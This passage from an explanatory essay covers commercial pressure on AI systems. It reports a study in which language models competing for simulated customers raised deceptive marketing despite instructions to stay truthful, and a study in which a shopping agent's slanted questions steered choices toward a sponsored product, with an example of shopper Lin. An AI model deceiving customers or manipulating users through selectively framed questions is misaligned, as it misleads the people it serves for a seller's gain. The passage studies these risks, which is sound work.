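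Newer experiments suggest that commercial goals can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models' sales pitches are more like V2's captions than therapy is. But V2's training standard includes a factuality criterion, whereas an instruction alone gives a model no reward for obeying it.

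Asking people what they want doesn't remove the risk, because the choice of questions can influence the answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping agent on 40 cases. The language model making the final choice picked the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases after neutral questions and in 70 percent after questions designed to favor that product. The targeted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none, even though every choice stayed within the shopper's budget.

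No human shoppers took part, so the size of the effect could be very different on a real platform. But the technique would be easy to copy. If a sponsored reel is light but fragile, a shop could ask Lin how important weight is to her and never mention durability. Her answers would all be true, and the shop could accurately explain that it had chosen the reel because she wanted a light one.
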